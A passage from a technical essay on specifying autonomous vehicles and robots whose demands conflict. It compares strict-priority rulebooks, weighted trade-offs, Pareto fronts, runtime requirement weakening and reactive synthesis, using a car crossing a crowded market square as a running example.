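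Censi and colleagues want this freedom, and cite the maxim "good specifications specify little". They think that nations or international bodies, rather than engineers, should set the priorities on safety and liability after a public debate. Manufacturers could then differ on the rest. They regard the order of all groups of rules as open to discussion, except that human safety comes first. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, likewise offers its own priority orders only as baselines, because different driving contexts need different ones.

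The number of rules is manageable but not small. The company's production code had about 15 rules for driving in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups.

### Adding detail without reversing earlier decisions

Before a car can drive, developers have to fill the gaps in a partial order. Censi and colleagues allow three operations for this.

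*Priority refinement* ranks two previously unranked rules. From best to worst, the four trajectories rank b, c, d, a if the developers put lane keeping above clearance, and c, d, b, a if they put clearance first. Censi and colleagues ran their planner with both rulebooks in a scenario where the car had to pass a stationary vehicle. The planned path stayed inside the lane but passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping came first, and it crossed the lane boundary when clearance came first.

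*Rule aggregation* merges two rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with positive weights. If each of two trajectories is better on one of the rules, equal rank alone does not decide between them, but the sum does. In another planning test, a car had to change lanes near an intersection. The developers summed a penalty for changing lanes too late and a penalty for turning, and the weight on turning determined where the car changed lanes.

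*Rule augmentation* adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

The paper's central theorem is that if x was strictly better than y before any of these operations, it still is afterwards. In the case of augmentation, x scored lower than y on at least one of the old rules, and that rule ranks above the new one, so this advantage makes up for anything x loses on the new rule. Under priority refinement, every rule that already outranked another continues to do so, so each of x's disadvantages still has a more important advantage to make up for it. The best trajectories under the refined rulebook were therefore already among the best under the original one. A regulator can publish a partial rulebook, and manufacturers who use only these operations cannot reverse its strict preferences.

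However, requiring new rules to go at the bottom is a serious restriction. Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook with regional additions, such as which side of the road to drive on. Under the theorem, the rule about which side to use would have to rank below passenger comfort, which would be absurd. To avoid this, the international rulebook would need a general rule from the start, such as keeping to whichever side local law requires. If a legislature later passes a law that outranks existing rules, the theorem no longer guarantees that the earlier preferences will be preserved.

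### Collisions the car causes and collisions others cause

Ranking resolves some conflicts in an obvious way. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double solid line. If the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, the car crosses. The decision is harder if another vehicle is coming the other way and the car will hit something whatever it does.

Censi and colleagues split the collision rule for such cases. One rule measures collisions for which the car is at fault, and a lower-priority rule measures collisions that somebody else causes. They tested this by giving their planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards the car. One was in the car's own lane, going against traffic, and the other was in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no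 more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop, which was too far even if the other vehicles stood still.

With a single collision rule that measured the expected speed at impact, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. With the split rule, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed, because avoiding blame took priority over reducing the impact speed.

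Strict priority makes this preference absolute, so the car chooses even the most severe collision that somebody else causes over the slightest one for which it would be at fault. Designers who find this unacceptable could rank harm to people above both fault rules, so that fault matters only when the expected harm is equal. The zero risk assigned to waiting in the market square already depends on a judgement about fault.

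### Finding the least bad trajectory

A rulebook ranks trajectories but does not generate them. Minimum-violation planning methods search for a trajectory that breaks the rules as little as possible.

Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, measure a trajectory's violation of a rule as the total duration of the parts that would have to be cut for the rest to comply, multiplied by the rule's weight. If a car spends four seconds in the wrong lane while passing a parked van, cutting those four seconds leaves a compliant trajectory, so the violation is four seconds times the weight. They add up the violations within each priority level and compare the totals level by level from the top.

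Their algorithm turns this into a shortest-path problem:

1. It represents each rule as an automaton, a simple machine that reads a trajectory step by step and accepts it only if it complies.
2. It adds transitions that let the automaton accept any trajectory, at a price for each violation.
3. It samples possible states of the car and links them into a graph of feasible movements.
4. It combines this graph with the automata and finds the path with the lowest price, using travel time to choose between equally compliant paths.

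As the number of samples grows, the result converges to the best trajectory. But the algorithm considers only trajectories that reach the destination, which effectively ranks arrival above every safety rule. If the only way to the destination led through people, the algorithm would look for the least bad way through them. In the market square, requiring arrival is harmless as long as the crowd eventually clears, because a car that waits still arrives.

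*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) expresses rules as temporal logic formulas that a trajectory either satisfies or violates. Each formula has a reward that a trajectory earns by satisfying it, and the planner maximises the total. Trying every subset of n formulas could take 2ⁿ searches, so the planner combines all the formulas into one weighted automaton and searches once.

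The planner was tested on a simulated military rescue with two drones and a ground vehicle. It earned 10 points for each of three captured units it brought back to base, 10 for following each of two rules about the order of the pickups, and 1 for each vehicle that returned to base intact. The mission could not succeed completely, because two of the units could not both be saved and at least one vehicle had to be sacrificed. The planner used up one drone in an attack, rescued two units and brought the remaining vehicles home. Saving all three vehicles would have earned only 3 points, so saving vehicles could never make up for abandoning a unit.

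These planners simplify the vehicle's movements, whereas *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) uses a detailed model of steering and acceleration. Its controller first tries to satisfy every rule. If that is impossible, it relaxes the lowest-priority class and tries again. If that also fails, it relaxes the second-lowest class while enforcing the lowest, then relaxes both, and only then relaxes the third-lowest. The procedure requires a complete ranking of the classes, so it cannot use a rulebook that leaves some pairs unranked.

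In one scenario, a car met a moving vehicle, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, and could not keep the required distance from both vehicles while driving at the minimum speed. These distances grow with speed, and relaxing only the minimum speed rule, the lowest-priority of the eight, let the controller find a trajectory that satisfied the other seven. That trajectory violated the speed rule with a score of 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1.

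The method follows the priority order strictly when choosing which classes of rules to relax, but less strictly when choosing how far to relax them. Once it has relaxed several rules, it minimises a weighted sum of their violations together with the control effort, giving higher weights to more important rules. A large improvement on a lower-priority rule can therefore outweigh a small loss on a higher-priority one.

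Researchers are still developing planners of this kind. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines strict priority with signal temporal logic's timed formulas for continuous quantities. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses rulebooks in model predictive control, in which a car plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. When several agents each have their own ranked goals, planning becomes a game and requires other methods.

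The choice of violation measure also limits which planning algorithms can be used. According to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, existing algorithms for rulebooks need the violation on a whole trip to equal the sum of the violations on its parts. Time spent too close to pedestrians meets this requirement, but the clearance shortfall in the market square does not, because it is the largest shortfall at any moment. If two stretches each have a shortfall of 0.4 metres, the shortfall over both is 0.4 metres, not 0.8.

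### Strict priority as a single score

Most optimisation software minimises a single number, so turning a strict order into a score would be convenient. Tůmová and colleagues show how to do this for yes-or-no rules. They give each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. With four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the top rule adds 8 to the score, which is more than the 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 added by breaking all the others. This works for any number of rules, because the weights below 2ᵏ add up to 2ᵏ − 1.

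The weights grow quickly with the number of rules. For 200 strictly ranked rules, the top weight would be 2¹⁹⁹, which has 60 digits, while a standard floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits. Comparing two lists of violations rule by rule, starting with the highest-ranked rule, is easier and gives the same result.

Weights cannot reproduce a strict priority between measures that can take any value in a range. If collision speed ranks above delay, any reduction in collision speed, however small, must outweigh the longest possible delay. Each time the reduction halves, the necessary weight doubles, so no weight is large enough for every reduction.

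No formula for a single score can reproduce this order, a result associated with the economist Gérard Debreu, who published it in 1954. Suppose one did, with lower scores for better trajectories. For each possible collision speed, take one trajectory without delay and one with a minute's delay. Their scores are the ends of an interval. Intervals for different speeds cannot overlap, because every trajectory with a lower collision speed must score below every trajectory with a higher one. Each interval contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each speed would have a fraction of its own. But a continuous range contains more speeds than there are fractions, since all the fractions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the speeds cannot. The score therefore cannot exist.

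The impossibility matters less in practice, because computers work with limited precision. If delays never exceed 600 seconds and the software distinguishes risks only in steps of one in a million, it can reproduce the strict priority order by counting a collision that is certain to happen as more than 600 million seconds of delay, and smaller risks in proportion. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) cites several papers on finding suitable weights for particular classes of problem.

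The result also explains why Censi and colleagues allow developers to merge only rules of equal rank. If developers added collision speed and delay with fixed weights, a long enough delay would outweigh a slight collision, even though collision speed ranks higher. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes weighted sums as the case in which all rules have equal rank.

### Trivial gains at the top

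Under strict priority, any improvement on a higher rule, however small, outweighs everything below it. In another of their scenarios, Xiao and colleagues departed from their own ranking to get the behaviour they wanted. A car approached a parked vehicle from which a pedestrian had just got out. With only the minimum speed relaxed, the controller stopped the car behind the parked vehicle. This was correct under their priorities, because it broke only the lowest rule. But they noted that stopping might not be desirable, and relaxed lane keeping and comfort as well. The car then drove around the parked vehicle, leaving its lane slightly.

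They also use their method to grade trajectories in tests, failing any trajectory for which the program finds a better one, even if it is only minimally better. They concede that this could make the failure rate undesirably high and suggest adding a "provisional pass".

Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because almost every movement carries some risk. The original rulebook judges a trajectory only after it is complete, when everyone knows whether there was a collision. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn extends it to planning by adding a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ to each rule:

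r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(τ) − γ, 0)

Here τ is the car's planned trajectory, and the risk measure ρ(τ) summarises how badly it may break the rule, given how others may respond. ρ could be an average, the worst case or a probability. Only the part of the risk above the threshold γ counts as a violation, so all trajectories with risk below γ tie on this rule, and lower-priority rules decide between them.

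In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car drives at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The highest-priority rule measures the square of the speed at a collision. Lane keeping comes second. Traffic flow and comfort come last, with no ranking between them.

| Option | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Squared collision speed if one does | Cost on other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
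| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | none |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | slight loss of traffic flow |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | loss of traffic flow and comfort |
| Move 1 metre sideways | 0.1% | 0 | leaves the lane |

Slowing down makes it more likely that somebody steps out, because pedestrians may think the car is letting them cross. Gentle braking therefore has an average squared collision speed of 1.75, compared with 0.225 if the car keeps going. With all thresholds at zero and the average as the risk measure, strict priority makes the car brake to a stop, because stopping and moving sideways both remove the danger but stopping keeps the car in its lane. A car with this rulebook would brake hard for every similar group on the pavement. If the designer accepts a collision probability of 0.1%, the car keeps going, because that option breaks none of the other rules. If the designer does not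 accept this risk but tolerates leaving the lane by 1 metre, the car moves sideways.

Applying the threshold to the risk of each trajectory separately keeps the order consistent, whereas ignoring small *differences* in risk between trajectories would make it inconsistent. Suppose the car ignores differences in risk below 1 in 10,000 and then prefers the faster option. Trajectory A has no risk and takes three minutes, B has a risk of 0.6 in 10,000 and takes two, and C has a risk of 1.2 in 10,000 and takes one. The car prefers B to A and C to B because they are faster, but it prefers A to C because that difference in risk is too large to ignore, so no option is best.

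Thresholds do not remove the objection completely. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a risk of 1.01 in 10,000 exceeds it by one in a million, and avoiding this excess still justifies any delay. Below the threshold, the car may accept a risk of almost 1 in 10,000 to save one second. If a fleet made 10,000 crossings a day at that risk, it would average about one collision a day.

In the market square, the results depend on both the threshold and the ranking. Delay here means time beyond the target of 120 seconds.

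| Order of rules | No threshold on collision risk | Threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, clearance, delay | Wait | Wait |
| Collision, delay, clearance | Wait | Creep |

Without a threshold on collision risk, the top rule, the car waits because waiting has zero risk, and the order of the other rules makes no difference. With the threshold, a risk of 1 in 100,000 counts as zero, so waiting and creeping tie on collision risk, while driving on is still too risky. If clearance is the next rule, the car waits because creeping falls 0.4 metres short. If delay is the next rule, the car creeps because waiting takes 480 seconds longer. Tolerating a clearance shortfall of 0.4 metres would also make the car creep, even with clearance ranked above delay.

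A regulator could also set the threshold and leave clearance and delay unranked. This would rule out driving on, which carries a higher collision risk than creeping, leaves less clearance and does not reduce delay. Manufacturers could then choose between waiting and creeping.

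## Trading demands off against one another

Under strict priority, no saving of time can make up for doing worse on a higher-ranked rule. The opposing view is that every demand can be traded against the others at some rate, so a large enough gain in time makes up for a small enough loss of safety. People who hold this view want the specification either to state the rate or to show the available trade-offs so that somebody can choose among them.

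### Putting a price on each demand

A weighted sum is the simplest way to state a rate. The engineer converts every demand into a common unit and adds up the results. In the market square, the unit can be seconds of delay. Suppose a metre of lost clearance costs 100 seconds and a collision costs 1 million seconds, or about eleven and a half days:

cost = crossing time + 100 × clearance shortfall + 1,000,000 × collision risk

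| Option | Crossing time | Lost clearance | Collision risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Creep | 90 | 40 | 10 | 140 |
| Drive on | 30 | 80 | 1,000 | 1,110 |

The car creeps if the weight given to a collision is between about 20,000 seconds (under six hours) and about 47 million seconds (a year and a half). It would drive on if the weight were lower and wait if it were higher. The engineer therefore does not need to know the weight precisely in this case.

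A weighted sum also prevents a trivial gain on one demand from overriding a large loss on another, as it can under strict priority. If one collision counts as much as 1 million seconds of delay, removing a one-in-a-million risk of collision is worth one second of delay.

### Options that a weighted sum never picks

An option is on the Pareto front if no other option is at least as good on every demand and better on at least one. All three options in the square are on the front if the demand is to cross as soon as possible. If crossing within 120 seconds is enough, Drive on loses its only advantage over Creep and is no longer on the front. Choosing an option off the front is a mistake however the demands are weighted.

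A weighted sum with positive weights always picks an option on the front, but it cannot pick every option there. Suppose a car and a group of shoppers have to share a narrow passage, and there are three ways to do it. The pairs give the minutes of delay for the passengers and for the shoppers:

(0, 10), (6, 6), (10, 0)

None of these options is better than another for both groups. If the passengers' delay has weight v and the shoppers' has weight w, the weighted totals are 10w, 6v + 6w and 10v. The smaller of 10w and 10v is at most their average, 5v + 5w, which is less than 6v + 6w. The middle option therefore never has the lowest total for any positive weights, although many people would consider it the fairest.

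Engineers cannot make the car behave moderately here by adjusting the weights, because it jumps straight from making only the shoppers wait to making only the passengers wait. They can instead set a limit, such as "minimise the passengers' delay, but never delay the shoppers by more than seven minutes", which selects (6, 6).

### Least time within a bound on risk

The same idea works when the demands are probabilities. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm that checks whether a system can meet several probability targets at once. A Markov decision process models a system as a set of states. In each state the controller chooses an action, and each action has fixed probabilities of leading to the possible next states. For the market square, a state could record where the car and the shoppers are, the actions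 could be stopping and creeping forward, and the probabilities would describe where the shoppers step next.

A strategy fixes the controller's next action for every history, or the probabilities with which it picks among several actions. Once the strategy σ is fixed, every temporal logic formula φ has a definite probability Pr^σ(φ) of being true. The algorithm answers this question for formulas φ₁ to φₖ and targets r₁ to rₖ:

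Is there a strategy σ such that Pr^σ(φᵢ) ≥ rᵢ for every i?

Etessami and colleagues give an example in which a controller has two goals and chooses once among three actions. Action A reaches the first goal with probability 0.6 and never reaches the second. Action B reaches the second goal with probability 0.8 and never reaches the first. Action C reaches each goal with probability 0.5. Suppose the controller must reach the first goal with probability at least 0.3 and should make the second as likely as possible. The best single action that meets this requirement is C, which reaches the second goal with probability 0.5. If the controller instead picks at random, taking C with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, it reaches the first goal with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.62.

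To find such mixtures, the algorithm first turns every formula into the goal of reaching certain states. It then sets up a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the expected numbers of times the controller takes each action in each state. The equations ensure that the controller leaves each state as often as it enters it, and the targets become inequalities. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the model but can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas. The full Pareto front can have too many corners to list, so Etessami and colleagues approximate it to any chosen accuracy. Engineers can then show people the front and ask them to pick a point on it, without first asking how much of one demand they would give up for another.

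PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, accepts queries of this kind. The manual page PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties* contains this example:

`multi(R{"power"}min=? [ C<=k ], R{"queue"}<=r [ C<=k ])`

The query returns the lowest expected power use over k steps achievable while keeping the expected queue total at or below r. For the car, crossing time would replace power use, and the probability of a collision the queue total.

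Suppose the bound on collisions in the square is 1 in 200,000 per crossing. Creeping has twice that risk, so waiting is the only option that meets the bound on its own, and it takes 600 seconds. But the car can toss a coin before each crossing, creep on heads and wait on tails. Its average risk is exactly 1 in 200,000, and its expected time is (600 + 90) / 2 = 345 seconds. No other mixture within the bound is faster, because driving on adds a hundred times as much risk as creeping and saves only one more minute.

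The coin toss is hard to defend to the shoppers because the bound holds only on average over many crossings, and someone who meets the car when it creeps faces a risk of 1 in 100,000. The mixture is enough if the bound is meant to limit the number of accidents across a fleet, but to protect each shopper at each crossing, the engineer has to exclude random strategies, which makes the car wait.

In the case of the shared passage, choosing between (0, 10) and (10, 0) by coin toss gives each group an average delay of 5 minutes, which is better for both than (6, 6). Over hundreds of trips, it is therefore right to reject the middle option, as the weighted sum does. On any one trip, however, one group waits ten minutes and the other does not wait, so people who want to share the burden every time still have a reason to prefer (6, 6).

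Whoever sets a bound also chooses, perhaps unknowingly, how much time to give up to avoid a collision. Tightening the bound in the square by one in a million means that the car creeps on 40% of crossings instead of 50%, which adds 51 seconds to the expected time, or 51 million seconds per collision avoided. This is higher than the earlier figure of 47 million because this query leaves out clearance.

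### Scoring how well a trajectory satisfies a formula

Signal temporal logic has its own way of turning demands into numbers. A robustness score, written ρ, measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. It is positive when the formula holds with room to spare and negative when it fails. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, set out the standard rules for calculating it:

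- ρ(f > 0) is the value of f.
- ρ(¬φ) = −ρ(φ).
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ) is the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).
- ρ(□φ) is the lowest score of φ at any moment in the time interval.
- ρ(◇φ) is the highest score of φ at any moment in the time interval.

In their example, a drone must stay at least 5 metres up for two seconds, and flies at 6, 3 and 5.5 metres. The margins are 1, −2 and 0.5, so the robustness score for "always" is the smallest of these, −2. A rulebook's violation measure could record the same 2-metre shortfall, but it would give every compliant flight zero, whereas robustness also distinguishes wide margins from narrow ones.

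Taking the minimum, as the rule for "and" does, can find compromises that a weighted sum misses. If each minute of delay in the shared passage counts as −1, the options (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) have combined scores of −10, −6 and −10, so (6, 6) wins. But suppose a fourth option, (6, 0), delays the passengers by six minutes and the shoppers not at all. It also scores −6, because the minimum depends only on the worst-off demand. An optimiser that uses only this score may therefore return (6, 6), which is off the Pareto front when (6, 0) is available.

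The minimum also depends on the units. Suppose the car must keep its clearance and cross within 120 seconds. The clearance score is the margin in metres, or zero if the car waits, and the deadline score is the number of seconds left before the deadline.

| Option | Clearance score (metres) | Deadline score (seconds) | Minimum | Deadline score (hours) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −480 | −480 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
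| Creep | −0.4 | 30 | −0.4 | 0.008 | −0.4 |
| Drive on | −0.8 | 90 | −0.8 | 0.025 | −0.8 |

The best option is to creep if lateness is measured in seconds, but to wait if it is measured in hours. Engineers can avoid this dependence on units by rescaling the scores before combining them, for instance by dividing each by the largest violation they would tolerate. In doing so, they set an exchange rate between seconds of lateness and metres of lost clearance, even if they don't call it that in the specification.

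### Requirements that give way at run time

Engineers can also state which requirements may be relaxed and leave how far to be decided while the system is running. *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2009) presents a requirements language for doing this. The language adds phrases such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE, AS MANY AS POSSIBLE and AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO to the conventional form of a contract requirement, "the system SHALL do something".

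One example used to illustrate RELAX is an office that must synchronise the contact lists on a worker's phone and computer every 30 minutes, which it cannot do if the network fails. The engineer could write an alternative for every kind of failure, but would miss those nobody foresaw. In RELAX, the engineer instead requires the office to synchronise AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO every 30 minutes, and the software works out how. The engineer also records which facts about the surroundings matter, which sensors can observe them, how the readings relate to the facts, and which other requirements the relaxation affects.

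These phrases get their meaning from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. For "roughly 2", Whittle and colleagues use a function that is 1 at 2 and falls to 0 at 1.5 and 2.5, so 2.25 counts as roughly 2 to a degree of 0.5. For "as early as possible", the degree is 1 with no delay and falls steadily as the delay grows, but it never reaches 0, so any delay satisfies the requirement to some degree.

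The engineer goes through the requirements, written as SHALL statements, one by one and marks as invariants those that must always hold. The others are candidates for relaxing if something uncertain in the surroundings could make them impossible to meet.

Whittle and colleagues tried this on a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old widow with high blood pressure. Originally, her fridge had to detect all food packages; in the relaxed version, it has to detect as many as possible, so that the home can divert resources in an emergency. They also relaxed the requirement that Mary drink enough, although they describe it as life-critical. The new version requires the home to get as close as possible to her minimum intake, and to ensure the minimum EVENTUALLY. Like the diamond in temporal logic, EVENTUALLY has no deadline, so the home would satisfy that clause even if Mary were short of water until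 next week.

RELAX doesn't specify how much of one demand to give up for another either. The notes on the fridge record that detecting fewer packages harms the diet plan and saves energy, but not how much energy would justify missing a package. *Modeling Uncertainty and Evolving Self-Adaptive Software* (2017) says RELAX can set the boundaries of adaptive behaviour but is limited when a system has to compute what to do. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps and their Role in the Requirements Engineering* (2011) describes a related method that comes closer to a decision rule. The method makes a limit such as six hours fuzzy, and the system switches to another configuration when the degree to which the limit is satisfied enters a set range.

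*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* raises a different objection, that the stakeholders may not be happy with what the designers chose to relax. In Mary's case, the researchers inferred these choices from an existing description of the home. They acknowledge that in a real project the choices belong to the stakeholders.

### Drones that compromise in flight

Chu and colleagues replaced the fuzzy degrees with robustness scores, which a drone can calculate and optimise while it flies. They studied conflicts between features, which are software components that different developers write for different purposes. In one example, a drone is carrying a donor organ to a hospital when turbulence drains its battery. The landing feature steers it towards the nearest land, and the delivery feature towards the hospital. A conventional controller ranks the features and ignores commands from the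 lower-ranked one.

Under the new method, the developer writes two versions of each requirement, the original and the weakest acceptable one. In the tests, the organ drone originally had to land when its battery fell below 40%, and this could weaken to 20%. The delivery requirement could not weaken at all. When features conflict, a program uses a model of the drone's movements to look for weakened requirements R₁′ and R₂′, together with actions that satisfy both, such that this sum is as small as possible:

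[ρ(R₁′) − ρ(R₁)] + [ρ(R₂′) − ρ(R₂)]

Each bracket is the amount by which weakening a requirement raises its score. The sum has no weights, so the units again determine how much of one requirement is traded for another. This does no harm for the organ drone, because only one requirement can be weakened. In the other test, a surveillance drone had to stay away from a pursuing drone and from the boundary of its area. Both distances were in metres, so the program treated being a metre closer to the pursuer as equal to being a metre closer to the boundary, however serious a collision with either would be.

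For each drone, Chu and colleagues generated 25 random scenarios and ran each one four times, twice with weakening and twice with a ranking. They predicted that weakening would give higher robustness scores, averaged over both requirements, and it did. They also predicted that weakening would more strongly guarantee the weakest acceptable requirements, but the results did not support this. The surveillance drone sometimes reached a position from which it could not avoid the boundary. No permitted weakening helped, so the program fell back on one feature's command. The lowest score on the boundary requirement was −22.26 with weakening and −46.26 with ranking, both low enough to violate even the weakened requirement.

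An average can also hide a bad result on one requirement behind a good result on the other. Chu and colleagues themselves recommend ranking for critical functions such as a car's emergency brake, where even a small loss of performance is unacceptable. Their method suits equally important requirements that can be relaxed temporarily. It takes 0.28 seconds on average, which is fast enough for a small drone whose controller needs a new command every half second.

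*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe and colleagues, 2024) extended the method so that a system also restores its requirements when conditions improve. In the paper's simulation, an underwater vehicle inspects a pipeline and has to regain sight of it within 5 seconds of losing it. In murky water it may take up to 15 seconds, and the limit tightens again when the water clears. Across 100 random scenarios, the vehicle inspected 86.10 metres of pipeline on average, compared with 49.63 metres for an existing method with preset responses, though the vehicle's results varied more from run to run. Unlike the existing method, it also planned its movements with a model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adjusting the requirements.

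In these experiments, the developers fixed in advance how much each requirement could be relaxed. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) instead rewrite a specification after one of its environment assumptions fails, and try to weaken the system's guarantees as little as possible.

### Demands that people refuse to price

Many people object to setting any exchange rate between collisions and time. At 1 million seconds per collision, 100,000 creeping crossings save 51 million seconds compared with waiting, and on average they hit one person. The collision offsets only 1 million of the seconds saved and the lost clearance another 4 million, so the weighted sum favours creeping. An objector can reply that no number of passengers arriving eight and a half minutes earlier justifies injuring a shopper, who gains nothing from the time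 saved and never agreed to the rate. Raising the rate does not meet this objection, because the objector rejects adding one person's injury to other people's minutes.

Defenders of trade-offs can answer that any car moving among people imposes some risk on them, and that human drivers accept such risks too. Even without a stated exchange rate between time and collisions, a bound of 1 in 200,000 already implies one of 51 million seconds per collision. This is a good reply to people who want the car to cross at noon but reject any exchange rate, though it doesn't answer someone who would rather keep the car out of the square.

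Hard limits can be combined with trade-offs among less important demands, which gives the objectors part of what they want. Sogokon and colleagues describe spacecraft requirements that have this form. For pointing error, the threshold is 1 degree and the objective is 0.08 degrees. For settling time after a turn, the threshold is 5 minutes and the objective is 2 minutes. They regard the thresholds as safety-critical and the objectives as highly desirable, so an engineer could trade the objectives off against one another but never against a threshold.

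In the market square, a hard limit of 1 in 10,000 on collision risk rules out driving on, whatever weight is given to collisions. This protects the shoppers if somebody sets the weight far too low. At 10,000 seconds per collision, the weighted sum is lower for driving on (120) than for creeping (about 130), so the car creeps only because of the limit.

The penalty for a collision still matters when the risk is below the limit. A rulebook with the same threshold lets the car take a risk just under it to save a single second. If a collision also counts as 1 million seconds of delay, that risk counts as nearly 100 seconds, and the car accepts it only if it saves at least that much time.

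A hard limit gives no guidance when every option exceeds it, for example when a crowd surges around a car that is already halfway across. The specification then needs a fallback rule, such as ranking the options by how far they exceed the limit. The limit also applies only to the estimated risk. The figure of 1 in 100,000 for creeping assumes that the shoppers make room. If they do not, and the true risk is 1 in 5,000, creeping breaks the limit, but the car will keep doing it as long as its model contains the old figure.

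## Other agents as opponents limited by written assumptions

The collision risk of 1 in 100,000 for creeping depends on a forecast of what the shoppers will do. Many researchers in formal methods avoid such forecasts by treating other people and machines as opponents who may do anything the specification does not explicitly rule out. A strategy that works against such an opponent also works when people are merely distracted or careless, so nobody has to estimate how many of them are.

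### A game between a system and its surroundings

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a specification. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, traces the problem to Alonzo Church, who posed it for circuits in 1965. One standard solution treats it as a game between two players, the environment and the system. In each round, the environment first sets everything the system does not control, such as where the pedestrians are. The system observes this and chooses an action, such as moving or waiting. The game never ends, and the system wins if the trajectory formed by all the rounds satisfies the specification.

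A strategy is winning if it succeeds against every sequence of environment moves. The specification is realisable if the system has a winning strategy, and that strategy is the controller.

Realisability is a stronger demand than consistency. According to Pnueli, researchers around 1981 treated the two as the same, and their solutions worked only if the environment fully cooperated. Some consistent specifications would require the system to know the future, for instance because its current output has to match a later input. The conflicting goals described earlier are consistent, but if the environment can bring about their boundary condition, such as high water and methane in the mine, an opponent will do so and the specification is unrealisable.

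The warehouse robot of Abeywickrama and colleagues loses its game in one round, because the environment can put a wall where the robot is standing. Written as a formula, the assumption that it needs is:

□(○wall = wall)

Each wall then stays in the same place from one step to the next. A robot that starts clear of the walls can win by never moving. This is correct but useless, so the specification also needs a guarantee that the robot does some work.

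Maoz and Ringert (2018), in *On the Software Engineering Challenges of Applying Reactive Synthesis to Robotics*, needed a similar assumption for a Lego forklift that carries cargo between stations. They had to specify that a station does not vanish while the forklift is standing on it. Written requirements are also the only limits on the system's own behaviour. An early controller destroyed the lifting mechanism by ordering the fork up when it was already up, because no requirement forbade this.

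### Crossing the square against an opponent

Suppose the market square consists of five strips, and the car can stop safely on each. In every one-second round, the crowd decides whether the next strip is clear, and the car then either crosses it or waits. The car has two guarantees:

□(move → clear)

◇across

The crowd can win by blocking the next strip in every round. The car then breaks the first guarantee if it ever moves, and the second if it waits for ever. The specification is therefore unrealisable, although the car could satisfy both guarantees when nobody is in the way.

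It becomes realisable with this assumption:

□◇clear

At every moment, another clear round is still to come, so there are infinitely many clear rounds. The car wins by moving whenever the next strip is clear and waiting whenever it is not. It never moves into a blocked strip, and the fifth clear round must eventually come.

The stalls close every evening, so the assumption is almost certainly true. But the guarantee is weak, because the car may not get across until after closing time. No strategy can guarantee a crossing within 120 seconds under this assumption, since the crowd can block the way for 121 seconds and then clear it. A stronger assumption is that at least one round in every block of 20 seconds is clear. The same strategy then gets the car across within 100 seconds, but this assumption may be false at noon.

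The order of moves within a round is also an assumption. If the car has to choose its move before the crowd does, the crowd can keep the strip clear while the car waits and step out when it moves. The specification is then unrealisable even with □◇clear. The engineer has to add the assumption that if the strip is clear when the car sets off, it stays clear until the car has crossed it.

### The cost of solving the game

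Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that synthesis from linear temporal logic takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The first exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton that may have several possible next states for the same input. The second comes from making this automaton deterministic, so that each input leads to only one next state. As an example of doubly exponential growth, 2 to the power of 2ⁿ is 65,536 for n = 4 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6. Pnueli recalls that the result discouraged research on the subject for a long time.

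Researchers made synthesis practical by restricting the formulas. The best-known restricted form is GR(1), short for general reactivity of rank 1, which Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, set out in full. At its core is an implication:

(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ)

If the environment makes each of the conditions p₁ to pₘ true again and again, the system must do the same for each of its goals q₁ to qₙ. Both sides can also have conditions on the starting state and rules for each step, such as "walls stay where they are". The square fits this form because the car stays across once it is across, so ◇across amounts to □◇across.

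The algorithm works backwards from a goal:

1. It starts with the states in which the goal is met.
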